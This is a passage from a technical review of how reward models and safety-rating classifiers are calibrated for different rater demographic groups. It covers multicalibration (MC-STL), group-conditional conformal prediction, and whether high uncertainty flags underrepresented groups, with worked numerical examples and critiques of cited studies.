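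*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) avoids group labels, arguing that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. It trains a set of reward functions so that the share scoring one response above another matches the share of people who prefer that response. In the example above, 80% of the functions would score the response higher. This preserves the minority view within the set, but it doesn't give the right probability for a particular group.

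### When the base rate changes

A reward model can also become miscalibrated for a group because the group's members give one answer more often overall than they did in the training data. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) analyse this kind of shift in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*. The base rate changes, but the cases that get each answer look the same as before.

Suppose a model predicts safety ratings for a group that called 20% of conversations unsafe in the training data. The odds of an unsafe rating are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If evidence in a particular conversation multiplies those odds by four, they rise to 1 and the model predicts 50%. If the group's base rate then doubles to 40%, the starting odds become 0.67, the same evidence raises them to 2.67, and the correct prediction is 73%. A conversation with a prediction of 20% should now get 40%. Every prediction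 is too low by the same amount in log odds, about 0.98, so the error appears entirely in the intercept and the slope stays at 1.

The shift could come from a change in the group's attitudes or from how the developer assembled the data. Training sets often contain extra examples of rare answers, and data cleaning like that in DICES can also change a group's rate. A pooled model can be miscalibrated for a group even without a shift over time. If most of its training ratings come from a group with a 20% base rate, its predictions will be too low for a group with a 40% rate unless differences in the conversations explain the gap.

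This problem does not arise when people choose between two responses shown in random order, because the base rate is one half in every group. If a researcher instead orders the pairs by content, for example by always listing a refusal first, a group that prefers refusals more often would have a different base rate.

Hiding group information from a model can widen the calibration gap between groups, because a model that can't distinguish groups with different base rates has to predict the same average for both. Parikh and colleagues trained classifiers on tables of personal data and on chest X-rays, and forced the internal representations to have the same distribution in each group. They subtracted the average prediction from the average outcome in each of two groups, then measured the difference between the two results. On Adult, an income dataset, that difference rose from 0.02 to 0.23.

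Different base rates cause a separate problem when a developer turns probabilities into decisions. Benger and Ligett show that applying one threshold to perfectly group-calibrated scores generally gives decisions that are more reliable for one group than for another. For example, a developer might keep only preference labels with a predicted probability of at least 70%. If half of one group's kept labels have a probability of 70% and half have 90%, 80% of them will be right. If nine tenths of another group's kept labels have a probability of 70% and the rest have 90%, only 72% will be right.

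### Overconfidence from majority labels

Some calibration errors affect every group because of how developers prepare the labels. When several people rate an item, developers often keep only the majority answer. If 70% of raters call a reply safe, the training label is "safe", and the model learns to predict a probability of safety close to 100%. This is accurate as a prediction of the majority vote, but it overstates the chance that an individual rater would call the reply safe.

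Tao and colleagues show that temperature scaling on majority labels can worsen calibration against individual answers. They used artificial data in which one cluster of cases has a 70/30 split, trained a small network on the majority labels, and applied temperature scaling with the same labels. The ECE against the majority vote fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, while the ECE against individual answers rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the error doesn't shrink as disagreement increases, and usually grows. They tested image classifiers and models of logical inference on real human labels, but didn't break down the results by group.

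The remedy is to calibrate against individual answers. Tao and colleagues found that calibrating against one randomly drawn answer per item worked as well as using the full distribution. That is encouraging for datasets like PRISM, where only one person judges each set of responses.

### MC-STL on demographic groups

Parappan and Henao measured calibration by demographic group for models that predict safety ratings. Their own method is MultiCalibrated Subjective Task Learning (MC-STL). On DICES-990 they used 14 groups: men and women; raters in India and the US; Asian, Black, Latin, White and other raters; three age bands; and two levels of education. On DIVE they used 10 groups based on gender, ethnicity and age. Each rating belongs to several groups, but no group covers a combination such as young Black women.

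MC-STL uses an existing encoder to turn the conversation, or the prompt and image, into a vector. It then adds the average of the learned vectors for the rater's groups. A small network converts the sum into the probability that the rating lies above each step on the scale. DICES has two steps because it has three possible answers, and DIVE has four steps.

The training loss has three parts. The first is the ordinary log loss on each rating. The second penalises the difference, within each group, between the actual and predicted shares of ratings above a step, with more weight on groups whose ratings differ most from the overall mix. The third keeps the group vectors small.

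The group penalty does not directly measure calibration. The "predicted share" is roughly the proportion of predictions that exceed the group's actual share. If 30% of a group's ratings lie above a step, the penalty pushes the model to put 30% of its predictions above 0.3. A model that correctly predicts 20% for half the conversations and 40% for the other half averages 30% and is perfectly calibrated, but it is penalized because half of its predictions exceed 0.3. MC-STL therefore lacks the guarantee of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm, and the case for using it depends on its test results.

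For DICES-990, Parappan and Henao held out the first 198 conversations, so the test covers new conversations but not necessarily new raters. They divided each group's predictions into decile bins, plotted predicted against observed frequencies, and fitted a straight line. The ideal line has a slope of 1 and a bias of 0, where bias is the line's height at a prediction of zero. This slope differs slightly from the logistic slope, and in the two-group example it would be 1.13 for the majority and −0.2 for the minority.

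The table gives the mean across groups, with the standard deviation between groups in brackets.

| Training method | DICES-990 slope | DICES-990 bias | DIVE slope | DIVE bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels only | 0.74 (0.07) | 0.09 (0.09) | 0.44 (0.12) | 0.21 (0.03) |
| Separate output for each rater, averaged | 1.11 (0.11) | −0.03 (0.07) | 0.69 (0.11) | 0.15 (0.03) |
| Separate output for each group | 0.93 (0.10) | 0.02 (0.02) | 0.78 (0.06) | 0.04 (0.04) |
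| Group descriptions in the input | 1.07 (0.05) | −0.01 (0.02) | 1.17 (0.17) | 0.12 (0.09) |
| MC-STL | 1.02 (0.04) | 0.02 (0.01) | 1.06 (0.07) | 0.00 (0.02) |

With majority labels, when the model predicts 90%, the observed frequency averages about 76% on DICES and 61% on DIVE. MC-STL almost eliminates this overconfidence and also ranks ratings better. The area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rises from 0.66 to 0.76 on DICES and from 0.57 to 0.68 on DIVE.

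Most of the slope error is common to all groups. The average squared distance of the slopes from 1 is the squared distance of their mean from 1, which is the shared part, plus the variance between groups. For majority labels on DICES, that is 0.26² + 0.07², so the shared part is 93% of the total. On DIVE it is 96%. MC-STL reduces the standard deviation between groups from 0.07 to 0.04 on DICES and from 0.12 to 0.07 on DIVE, but it improves the mean much more.

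By contrast, the bias on DICES with majority labels has a standard deviation between groups of 0.09, as large as its mean, and MC-STL reduces the standard deviation to 0.01. Different base rates between groups would produce this pattern, since they mainly move the line up or down. Parappan and Henao also trained a version of MC-STL without the group penalty. Its slope was 0.82 with a standard deviation of 0.04, and its bias was 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.07. The group vectors alone were therefore enough to make the slopes similar across groups, while the penalty removed the remaining shared overconfidence and most of the difference in bias.

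Another of their experiments suggests that the majority labels cause much of the overconfidence. They assigned individual DICES ratings to random groups, which carry no information about the rater, and trained on all the ratings. The mean slope was 1.20, so the model was underconfident. This is the closest they come to testing a pooled model trained on individual answers. The standard deviation was 0.10, presumably across the random groups. If so, the 0.07 found between real groups with majority labels could easily be due to chance.

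A standard deviation can also hide one badly miscalibrated group. Thirteen groups with a slope of 0.76 and one with a slope of 0.49 would produce the mean of 0.74 and standard deviation of 0.07 found on DICES. Parappan and Henao plot slopes for individual groups only on a different dataset, about values, so their results don't show whether, for instance, the 11 Black raters in DICES-990 are the exception. Overlap between groups also hides differences. The figures for women include women from both countries and every ethnicity, which pulls them towards the overall average.

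### Rare value classes and preference data

ValuePrism, the dataset about values, contains about 31,000 situations and 218,000 judgments that support or oppose an action, each with a written reason. It has no information about the annotators. Parappan and Henao grouped the judgments both by clustering similar reasons and by matching them to the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include tradition, security and achievement.

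Differences between groups were larger here. With majority labels and the ten Schwartz values, the mean slope was 0.42 and the standard deviation was 0.18. MC-STL brought the mean to 0.98 and the standard deviation to 0.06 when trained and tested on the same ten groups.

MC-STL failed mainly when the training groups and test groups differed. Parappan and Henao trained it on three clusters of reasons concerning duties and tested it on the Schwartz values. It was well calibrated for values that appeared often in the data and poorly calibrated for those that barely appeared. They couldn't assess stimulation, which accounted for under 0.1% of the judgments, because all of those judgments had the same label. The poor calibration on rare values is consistent with scarce groups getting less reliable probabilities, but a calibration slope is also hard to estimate from few judgments, so some of the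 apparent failure may be noise. Training on the Schwartz values improved calibration, which suggests that a rare group benefits from being labeled as its own group during training.

MC-STL's version for reward models learns a separate temperature for each group and adds the group's vector to both responses before scoring them. The temperature alone couldn't reverse a preference, which the minority in the two-group example would require. The vector can, but only if the scoring network is nonlinear, because in a linear network it would add the same amount to both scores.

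Parappan and Henao tested this version on Anthropic's HH data, which doesn't record who made each choice. They used seven value classes that other researchers had attached to the pairs, such as "Justice & Rights" and "Information Seeking". The mean slope was 1.13 (standard deviation 0.15) for the baseline model and 1.00 (standard deviation 0.06) for MC-STL. Accuracy rose only from 61% to 64%.

Here the baseline was underconfident on average, and variation between classes accounted for about 57% of the squared slope error, a far larger share than variation between demographic groups did on DICES or DIVE. A reward model's calibration can therefore differ considerably between kinds of choice. But the classes describe the values at stake in a pair, and the choices in any class could have been made by raters of any country, age band or ethnicity.

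## Coverage within a group

Conformal prediction gives each case a set of possible answers or an interval of scores that should contain the rater's actual answer at a chosen rate, called the coverage. The method works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, but a poor model gets wider intervals.

### From past errors to an interval

The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs labelled cases that the model didn't train on, called the calibration set. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, describe it for classification, and the same steps work for a rater's score from 0 to 100:

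1. Set aside 100 scored responses.
2. For each one, compute the distance between the score the model predicted and the score the rater gave. This distance is the nonconformity score. Any other measure that grows as the fit gets worse would also do.
3. Sort the distances and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here n is 100 and α, the permitted error rate, is 10%, so the position is 91.
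4. Add that distance to each new prediction and subtract it. If the 91st smallest distance is 28 points and the model predicts a score of 50, the interval runs from 22 to 78.

If the new case comes from the same source as the other 100, its distance is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 91/101 (90.1%) chance of being no larger than the threshold. This guarantee assumes only that the 101 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely.

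In this simple version, every interval has the same width, so the width doesn't indicate which predictions are doubtful. Pan and colleagues start from a model that predicts quantiles, which lets the width vary from case to case.

For a choice between two responses, the nonconformity score can be one minus the probability the model gave the response the rater picked. If the threshold is 0.7, the set includes every response with a probability of at least 0.3. When the model gives the two responses probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the set contains only the first, and when it gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the set contains both. A set with both responses always contains the rater's choice but doesn't predict which one it is.

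Preference data is noisy enough to produce many sets that contain both responses. The reward model that Parappan and Henao trained on Anthropic's HH data predicted 64% of choices correctly, so it was wrong on 36 pairs in every 100. With a 90% coverage target, the sets can miss the chosen response on only 10 of those, so the other 26 must get both responses. A calibrated model is wrong on at most half of the pairs that get both, so at least 52 pairs in every 100 must get both. Lowering the target to 70% would reduce that minimum to 12 but give a much weaker guarantee.

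A better model can't fully solve this. If every pair splits raters 70/30, even a perfect pooled model has to return both responses for two thirds of the pairs to reach 90% coverage. Numerical scores like PRISM's are more promising for a coverage test because even a wide interval can rule out some scores.

The interval has to contain an individual rater's score, which is much harder to predict than the group's average. Suppose 100 people score a response, with an average of 60, a standard deviation of 20 and a roughly bell-shaped spread. A 90% interval for the true average runs from about 57 to 63, and only about 13% of individual scores fall inside it. A 90% interval for the next person's score runs from about 27 to 93. A researcher who checked this wider interval against group averages would find nearly perfect coverage but learn very little about whether it covers 90% of individual scores.

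### A 90% average

Marginal coverage is the rate over all cases together, and it is all that the procedure above guarantees:

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

Here Y is the rater's answer, X is what the model knows about the case, and C(X) is the set or interval. Group-conditional coverage requires the same rate in every group a:

P(Y ∈ C(X) | A = a) ≥ 1 − α

Suppose the majority group makes up 90% of raters, and 93% of its scores fall inside their intervals. The minority makes up the other 10%, and 63% of its scores do. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 93% + 0.1 × 63% = 90%, which exactly meets the target. But 37% of the minority's scores fall outside their intervals, more than five times the majority's 7%.

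The marginal guarantee would allow much lower coverage for the minority. Because the group is so small, overall coverage could be 90% even with zero coverage for the minority, provided everyone else was always covered. Cresswell and colleagues expect low coverage for groups that are scarce in the training data, because the model may be less accurate or worse calibrated for them. The single threshold of 28 points comes mostly from the majority's errors, so it is too small for a group with larger errors.

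### One threshold for each group

Mondrian conformal prediction fixes this by sorting the calibration cases into groups and computing a separate threshold for each. In the example, the majority's threshold might fall to 25 points and the minority's rise to 45. For a predicted score of 50, the interval would then run from 25 to 75 for a majority rater and from 5 to 95 for a minority rater. The pooled reward model doesn't change, but the developer has to know which group the rater belongs to before choosing the interval.

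Mondrian conformal prediction requires groups that don't overlap, but people belong to several demographic groups at once. Treating every combination of attributes as its own group quickly leaves too few cases in each, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes, as Zhou and Sesia (2024) point out in *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups*. Their method finds the attribute with the worst-covered group. If that group's error rate is clearly above the target, the method calibrates separately on that attribute and adds the resulting answers to the ordinary set. This protects the groups defined by the selected attribute but doesn't guarantee coverage for all the others.

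Another approach computes a threshold for each broad group and gives each person the largest threshold among their groups. According to *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Jung, Noarov and colleagues, 2022), this systematically makes the sets too large. The paper's first algorithm, BatchGCP, instead starts with a threshold and adds an adjustment for each group the person belongs to. If the starting threshold is 28 and the adjustments are +4 for women and −6 for raters in India, a woman in India gets a threshold of 26.

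BatchGCP fits all the adjustments together by minimising the pinball loss, which at a 90% target is

0.9 × (s − t) if s is above t, and 0.1 × (t − s) otherwise

where t is the threshold and s is the nonconformity score. A threshold that is 10 points too low for a case adds 9 to the loss, while one that is 10 points too high adds 1. The best balance puts 90% of the scores below the threshold, and fitting one adjustment per group achieves this balance within every group at once.

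Coverage in every group doesn't guarantee sensible sets. A procedure that returns every possible answer in a random 90% of cases and no answer in the other 10% has 90% coverage in every group. The second algorithm from Jung and colleagues, BatchMVP, prevents this by also requiring 90% coverage among the cases that share a threshold. Like multicalibration, it repeatedly finds a group and threshold where coverage isn't 90% and adjusts the threshold for those cases. On US census data with groups defined by race and gender, both algorithms had better group coverage than either a single threshold or the largest-threshold rule.

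A chatbot often doesn't know who is using it. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) partly addresses this problem with a method that allows overlapping groups and partial membership, where a person belongs to a group with some probability. For each possible score, the method estimates how likely someone giving that score is to belong to each group, and uses those probabilities to mix the groups' thresholds. If scores of 10 for a certain response come almost entirely from the minority, whether 10 goes into the interval depends mostly on the minority's threshold. The guarantee depends on good estimates of those probabilities, which a developer can learn only from data that records raters' groups.

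Ideally, coverage would be 90% for every individual. Mathematicians have proved that no method can guarantee this with informative intervals unless it makes assumptions about the data. A particular combination of prompt, response and rater typically occurs once or not at all. Unless we assume that similar cases get similar answers, we can't infer anything about that combination from the rest of the calibration set, so a safe interval has to cover nearly the whole scale. Guaranteeing coverage for each group is a compromise, and a rater who is unusual within their group may still get intervals that nearly always miss their actual rating.

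### How many raters a threshold needs

The 90.1% above is an average over all the calibration sets a researcher might have drawn. Any one set gives a threshold that is somewhat too high or too low. If the cases are independent and ties are rare, true coverage follows a beta distribution, with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points for 20 calibration cases, 3 for 100 and 1.3 for 500. With 20 cases, true coverage has roughly a 7% chance of being below 80%. With fewer than nine, no distance in the calibration set is large enough to support a 90% guarantee, so the interval has to span the whole scale.

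Calibrating each group separately gives the smallest group the least stable threshold. Methods for overlapping groups share some information between groups but don't remove the problem. Bairaktari and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks with the square root of the average number of calibration cases per group, so halving the bound takes four times as many cases.

They also tested their method on a toxicity classifier for online comments. It had the best average group coverage when there were more than 500 calibration cases per group. With 250, a simpler method that only separated toxic from non-toxic comments did better. The groups were identities mentioned in the comments, such as a religion or a gender, and they didn't look at who had rated the comments. Still, these sample sizes are a concern for PRISM's country studies outside the UK and US, which average 27 people each.

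PRISM has about 46 scored responses per participant, but many scores from each of those 27 people don't make up for having so few people. The usual coverage guarantee requires exchangeable cases, and repeated answers by one rater break that assumption when the system is applied to someone new. For example, a person who scores everything harshly contributes about 46 errors in the same direction.

As an extreme example, suppose the 100 calibration scores come from five raters with 20 each, and the model's error is the same on everything a given rater scores. The 91st smallest error then belongs to the rater with the largest errors. A sixth rater has a 5/6 chance of having smaller errors than that person, so average coverage for new raters is 83% instead of 90%. Realised coverage also has a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. Real raters are less uniform, so the true loss is between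 this case and no loss. The problem disappears if the system will serve only the same five people and the calibration scores are a random sample of theirs, but for new users the analysis has to treat the rater as the unit.

### Conformal intervals on a reward model

Pan and colleagues trained their conformal reward model, Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling (UARM), on three datasets, using scores for helpfulness, overall quality and severity of harm as the rewards. They held out 20% of the training data for calibration and aimed for 90% coverage.

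They ranked the responses by interval width and measured prediction error on the half with the narrowest intervals. On the helpfulness data, the model explained 54% of the variance in that half. The best competing method explained 53%, and a baseline without uncertainty, tested on randomly chosen halves, explained 36%. On the other two datasets the model explained 79% and 98.5%, again more than every competing method. Narrow intervals therefore seem to identify responses that the model predicts well, but the methods also differ in how they predict the score, so some of the gain may come from better predictions.

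This result concerns flagging on whole datasets. Pan and colleagues don't report how often the intervals contained the true reward, and they don't break any result down by rater group.

UARM's coverage provably approaches 90% for each prompt and response as the data grows, under certain assumptions. One is that the rewards for a given response have a single peak, which fails for responses that divide groups. Suppose 90% of raters score a response near 80 and the other 10% score it near 20. UARM builds its interval from the shortest run of neighbouring quantile slices that is long enough, which here would be around 80. Coverage for the response would be about 90%, with nearly every majority rater inside the interval and every minority rater outside it. Even when a per-response guarantee holds, it does not determine which raters the interval misses.

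The calibration set comes from the same distribution as the training data, but a chatbot produces new kinds of responses as it is trained. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift of this kind could make the intervals unreliable.

### Conformal scores without coverage

Two studies of content moderation compare rater groups using parts of the conformal method. In *Are you sure?*, Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025) examined 11 hate-speech classifiers, including three general language models given only a prompt. They used the SBIC and CREHate datasets and divided the raters into white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women.

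For each rating, they computed the Brier score of the model's prediction against the rater's own label and subtracted the Brier score against a majority label. They then counted the negative, zero and positive differences, and measured how far each group's proportions diverged from the overall proportions. They conclude that the models are most uncertain about the labels of non-white raters.

On SBIC, one of the two non-white groups diverged most for all 11 models. On CREHate, however, non-white men diverged least for 10 of the 11. The exception is the classifier Twitter-Roberta-Base, whose published CREHate figures are identical to another model's SBIC figures, which suggests a copying error. Only SBIC therefore supports the claim about non-white raters in general.

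It is also unclear how much the measure reveals about the models. The difference is zero whenever a rater agrees with the majority label, whatever the model predicts, and over 90% of the labels in both datasets match the overall majority. The model mostly affects the sign of the remaining differences. A group that supplies most of the ratings will also almost automatically resemble the overall proportions.

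Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, used four language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and four moderation datasets. They described each rater by the three quartiles of the nonconformity scores between that rater's labels and the model's predictions. They described the model by the same quartiles, computed only where it chose a label that no human had given. The larger models were more confident in these labels than the smaller ones, which suggests that uncertainty may not work well as a warning.

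Only one dataset, about offensiveness, had enough demographic balance to compare groups. Lai and colleagues calculated what share of each group was among the quarter of raters most similar to the model, so 25% would be expected if similarity were unrelated to group. When they built the model's profile from the other three datasets, the share was always lowest for men aged 18–30 from Sub-Saharan Africa, at 21–22%, and highest for women aged 30–50 from Oceania, at 28–29%. When they built it from the offensiveness dataset itself, the share for the same group of men ranged from 13% to 27% depending on the model.

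The young African men were also the largest group, with 169 raters. Lai and colleagues take this as evidence that a larger annotator pool wouldn't fix the mismatch, and they suspect that the texts used to train the models underrepresent African perspectives. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the size of the rater group doesn't indicate its share of those texts. The gap is also modest. With 169 raters, the standard error of the share is about 3 percentage points, so 21–22% is roughly one standard error below 25%, and it is the lowest of ten groups.

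Neither study measures coverage. Nonconformity scores come from step 2 of the conformal procedure, and measuring coverage also requires choosing a threshold, building the sets and counting how many contain the rater's answer. Groups with the same average score can have different coverage. If one group's errors are always 20 points and another's are 10 points in 80% of cases and 60 points in the rest, both average 20 points, but a threshold of 28 covers all cases in the first group and only 80% in the second. Two groups with very different average errors can also both get 90% coverage when each has its own threshold.

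### Equal coverage and unequal sets

For a fixed model and nonconformity score, the only way to raise a poorly predicted group's coverage is to add answers to its sets, as in the example where the minority's interval grew to span 90 of the 100 points. Cresswell and colleagues argue that this can do harm because people benefit less from a long list of answers than from a short one.

They tested this in preregistered experiments with 600 participants from Prolific and three tasks:

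- naming the occupation of a person in a photo shown for one second, with 20 options and the photos grouped by the person's apparent age
- naming the occupation described in a short biography, with 10 options, grouped by the gender of the person described
- naming the emotion in an actor's voice, with eight options, grouped by the actor's gender

For each task, one group of 50 people worked without help, and three other groups of 50 saw prediction sets built by different methods, all aiming for 90% coverage. One method used a single conformal threshold, another used Mondrian calibration, and the third, called average-k, used a probability cut-off that fixes the average set size. Each person did 20 practice trials and then 50 real ones, which gave 30,000 responses across all tasks.

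The benefit ratio in the table compares groups by how much the sets helped. For each group, Cresswell and colleagues divided the odds of a correct answer with the sets by the odds without them, after adjusting for difficulty. They then divided the largest result by the smallest. A ratio of 1 means the sets helped equally with every group.

| Task | Method | Largest coverage gap (points) | Largest gap in average set size | Benefit ratio |
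|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | Single threshold | 11.4 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| Photos | Mondrian | 2.6 | 3.16 | 1.51 |
| Photos | Average-k | 5.8 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Biographies | Single threshold | 2.7 | 0.03 | 1.12 |
| Biographies | Mondrian | 0.0 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| Biographies | Average-k | 3.3 | 0.01 | 1.34 |
| Voices | Single threshold | 3.9 | 0.07 | 1.01 |
| Voices | Mondrian | 0.6 | 0.71 | 1.28 |
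| Voices | Average-k | 2.8 | 0.12 | 1.02 |

In all three tasks, Mondrian calibration narrowed the coverage gap compared with a single threshold but made the benefits less equal. For photos of older people, the odds of a correct answer were 9% lower with Mondrian sets than with no help, though that difference isn't statistically significant. Many single-group estimates are similarly uncertain, so the conclusion depends on the effects having the same direction in all three tasks.

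Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalising set sizes instead of coverage. Across their experiments, large differences in set size tended to go with unequal benefits, while differences in coverage didn't. On the biographies, however, Average-k gave the two genders almost identical set sizes, yet its benefit ratio of 1.34 was as bad as Mondrian's.

Zhou and Sesia had already argued for equal coverage. They accept that it can produce sets of unequal size, but regard the inequality as useful information. A decision-maker who sees a larger set can tell that the model is less reliable for that group and be more careful. The photo experiment suggests that people don't always manage to use this warning, although participants had one second to look and couldn't ask for a second opinion. A moderator who can pass a doubtful case to a colleague might do better with the same sets.

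The dispute is partly about what the sets are for. Coverage is the right test of whether a model's stated uncertainty is accurate for a group, but if the sets are meant to help someone reach a decision, the quality of that decision matters most. Shrinking the minority's interval from 45 points to the majority's 25 would equalize the widths but push the minority's coverage below even the original 63%, though the intervals would still be labeled 90%. A researcher should report both coverage and width for each group, since equal coverage with very unequal widths means that the model predicts one group poorly and its stated uncertainty correctly reflects this. More data from that group would narrow its intervals only if the extra uncertainty is epistemic.

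The experiments also differ from preference prediction in ways that limit the comparison. The groups were the people in the photos, biographies and recordings, and every question had one correct answer. People don't usually read a reward model's intervals. The intervals feed into training, where a wide one can weaken the training signal. UARM multiplies the signal from each response by a weight of S / (S + N), where S is the variance of the real differences between responses and N is a noise variance proportional to the square of the interval's width. If S and N are equal, the weight is 0.5. Doubling the width quadruples N and cuts the weight to 0.2. If a developer widened one group's intervals to restore its coverage and then trained a chatbot for that group with this weighting, the chatbot would learn less from the group's predicted preferences.

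## Whether high uncertainty flags underrepresented groups

If a reward model's uncertainty rose for the groups it predicts badly, a developer could find those groups just by looking at the most uncertain cases. The argument for expecting this is that epistemic uncertainty, the part that more data could reduce, is high where training data are scarce, and data from underrepresented groups are scarce.

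An ensemble's members tend to disagree when few training examples resemble the input, which for a pooled reward model is a prompt and a response. Scarce data from a group means that its members made few of the choices in the training data, but those choices may concern the same kinds of text as everyone else's. That scarcity is therefore a reason to expect high uncertainty only if the group's text is itself unusual or the model receives some information about the rater.

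A group can also be badly underrepresented without being short of data, because underrepresentation is relative. Epistemic uncertainty depends on the absolute amount of data. A group that makes 2% of a million choices still contributes 20,000. If these all concerned similar pairs, a researcher could estimate how often the group makes a given choice with a standard error of about 0.35 percentage points.

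Even unusual text may not produce much disagreement if, as Gleave and Irving suspected, ensemble members copied from one pretrained model are too alike.

### When all groups ask the same things

In the two-group example, a pooled model gives a response an 80% chance of being chosen, while 84% of the majority and 44% of the minority choose it. Suppose the training data contain 10,000 choices on comparable pairs. The standard error of the pooled frequency is

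√(0.8 × 0.2 / 10,000) = 0.004

or 0.4 percentage points. Ensemble members trained on different random samples of such choices would nearly all predict between 79% and 81%. The minority error is 36 points, 90 times the standard error.

Collecting more data in the same proportions makes uncertainty a weaker warning of the minority error. The standard error falls from 4 points with 100 choices to 0.04 with a million, but the minority error stays at 36 points. About 1,000 of the 10,000 choices came from the minority, which is enough to reveal the error, since they give an estimate of the minority's 44% frequency with a standard error of 1.6 points. The pooled model misses it because it averages these choices with the majority's.

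Eisenstein and colleagues found a similar failure in real reward models, though not one about groups. The members of their ensembles agreed with each other in overrating formulaic answers. Members that learn a majority's taste from the same pooled choices would also agree with each other, even when scoring answers for people who don't share that taste.

### When a group writes differently

Writing in a rarer language or asking about rarer topics does change the model's input, and an experiment with photographs shows how this could raise uncertainty. In *Characterizing Sources of Uncertainty to Proxy Calibration*, Ghandeharioun, Eoff and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to recognise emotions in faces and used Monte Carlo dropout to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The photographs with the highest epistemic uncertainty included dark-skinned faces, a face seen from an unusual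 angle and a very brightly lit one. People agreed almost perfectly on how to label some of these, so the difficulty lay with the model.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues blame an earlier stage of training, which used photographs of celebrities, most of them white. Their evidence on skin colour is a few example images, with no average by group. The groups also describe the people pictured rather than the raters. But a face is part of the input, so the model can respond to an unfamiliar one.

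For a reward model, the equivalent is unfamiliar text. If a developer trains the model on preference comparisons in English and then serves Italian users, its uncertainty may well rise. But the underlying language model was probably trained on a lot of Italian, so the text can be familiar even though the reward model has no data on Italian users' preferences.

The warning also depends on the text, not the person. It would appear for an Italian user with majority tastes but not for a religious American asking in English for travel advice. Different groups in PRISM raise many of the same topics, so topic alone would identify few of them. Language seems more promising, at least for groups defined by country.

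### When the input includes the rater

The original argument is much stronger when the model is given each rater's group, because uncertainty then rises as a group's data shrink. With the same 10,000 choices, the standard error is 0.4 points for the majority, which made 9,000 of them, and 1.6 points for the minority, which made 1,000. If the minority had made only 50 choices, its standard error would be about 7 points. Group labels also remove most of the 36-point error, since the model can learn a separate frequency for each group.

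An ensemble may still fail to show this uncertainty. A network trained on very few minority examples can learn to ignore the group label. If every member does this, they will all predict about 80% for the minority, so their predictions will agree.

A developer could instead supply the rater's earlier choices. Suppose the model has learned that there are two kinds of rater but has no label for a newcomer. Its prediction of 80% is then an average of the two groups' frequencies, weighted by a 90% chance that the newcomer belongs to the majority and a 10% chance that they belong to the minority. Because the two frequencies are 40 points apart, the standard deviation around this prediction is 12 points, 30 times the pooled figure.

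Suppose the newcomer rejects the favoured response on a similar pair, and that choices within each group are independent. The probability that this person belongs to the minority rises to 28%, the prediction falls to 73%, and the standard deviation grows to 18 points. After three such rejections, the figures are 83%, 51% and 15 points. Every newcomer initially gets the same warning, which marks the pair as one on which people differ, and the warning starts to distinguish individuals only after they have made some choices.

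### How to test a flag

Three measurements, each taken separately for every group, show whether flagging works:

- **Mean uncertainty** is the average of the model's uncertainty over the group's cases.
- **Ranking** asks whether uncertainty is higher on the cases the model gets wrong. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen error has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct prediction, with ties counting as half.
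- **Abstention** removes the least certain cases and recalculates each group's error on the rest. A developer who doesn't know the users' groups has to apply one threshold to everybody.

A group can have high average uncertainty and still have poor ranking. In this invented example, the model reports an uncertainty of either 0.1 or 0.3 for each choice.

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Choices | 1,000 | 100 |
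| Choices with high uncertainty | 300, of which 130 wrong | 80, of which 32 wrong |
| Choices with low uncertainty | 700, of which 70 wrong | 20, of which 8 wrong |
| Mean uncertainty | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Error on all choices | 20% | 40% |
| Error after removing high uncertainty | 10% | 40% |

Mean uncertainty is higher for the minority, whose choices the model predicts less well. Within the minority, however, errors are as common among low-uncertainty choices as among high-uncertainty ones. Abstaining on high-uncertainty choices therefore halves the majority's error rate but leaves the minority's unchanged, even though the model abstains on four fifths of the minority's choices. The gap in error rates between the two groups grows from 20 to 30 percentage points.

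Ranking pairs by uncertainty to find errors can even be worse than chance for a minority group. Suppose a pooled model scores two equally common kinds of pair. On the first kind it predicts 80%, and the majority and minority choose the favoured response 84% and 44% of the time, as before. On the second it predicts 65%, which is right for both groups. The model is therefore less certain about the pairs where its probabilities are accurate for everyone. For the minority, the favoured response loses 56% of the time on the first kind and only 35% on the second. The AUROC for detecting errors from uncertainty is 0.63 for the majority and 0.39 for the minority. If the system abstains on the second kind, the majority's error falls from 25.5% to 16%, while the minority's rises from 45.5% to 56%.

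AUROC also has a weakness with preference data. If every pair splits raters 80/20, a pair's uncertainty can't be used to tell which individual choices will go against the majority, so the AUROC is 0.5 even when the predicted probabilities are perfect. Where several members of a group have judged the same pair, a fairer test compares the uncertainty with the gap between the predicted probability of a choice and the share of the group that made it.

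As of October 2026, no published study appears to have used any of these measurements to compare a reward model's uncertainty across groups of raters. The closest evidence comes from group-by-group tests of other kinds of classifier, and from tests of reward models that did not separate the results by group.

### Average uncertainty in small groups

The best-known support for the original argument comes from tabular data. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained small neural networks to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. They measured uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout and with a Bayesian neural network, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. With each method, they ran the model 1,000 times on each person's data and took the standard deviation of the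 outputs.

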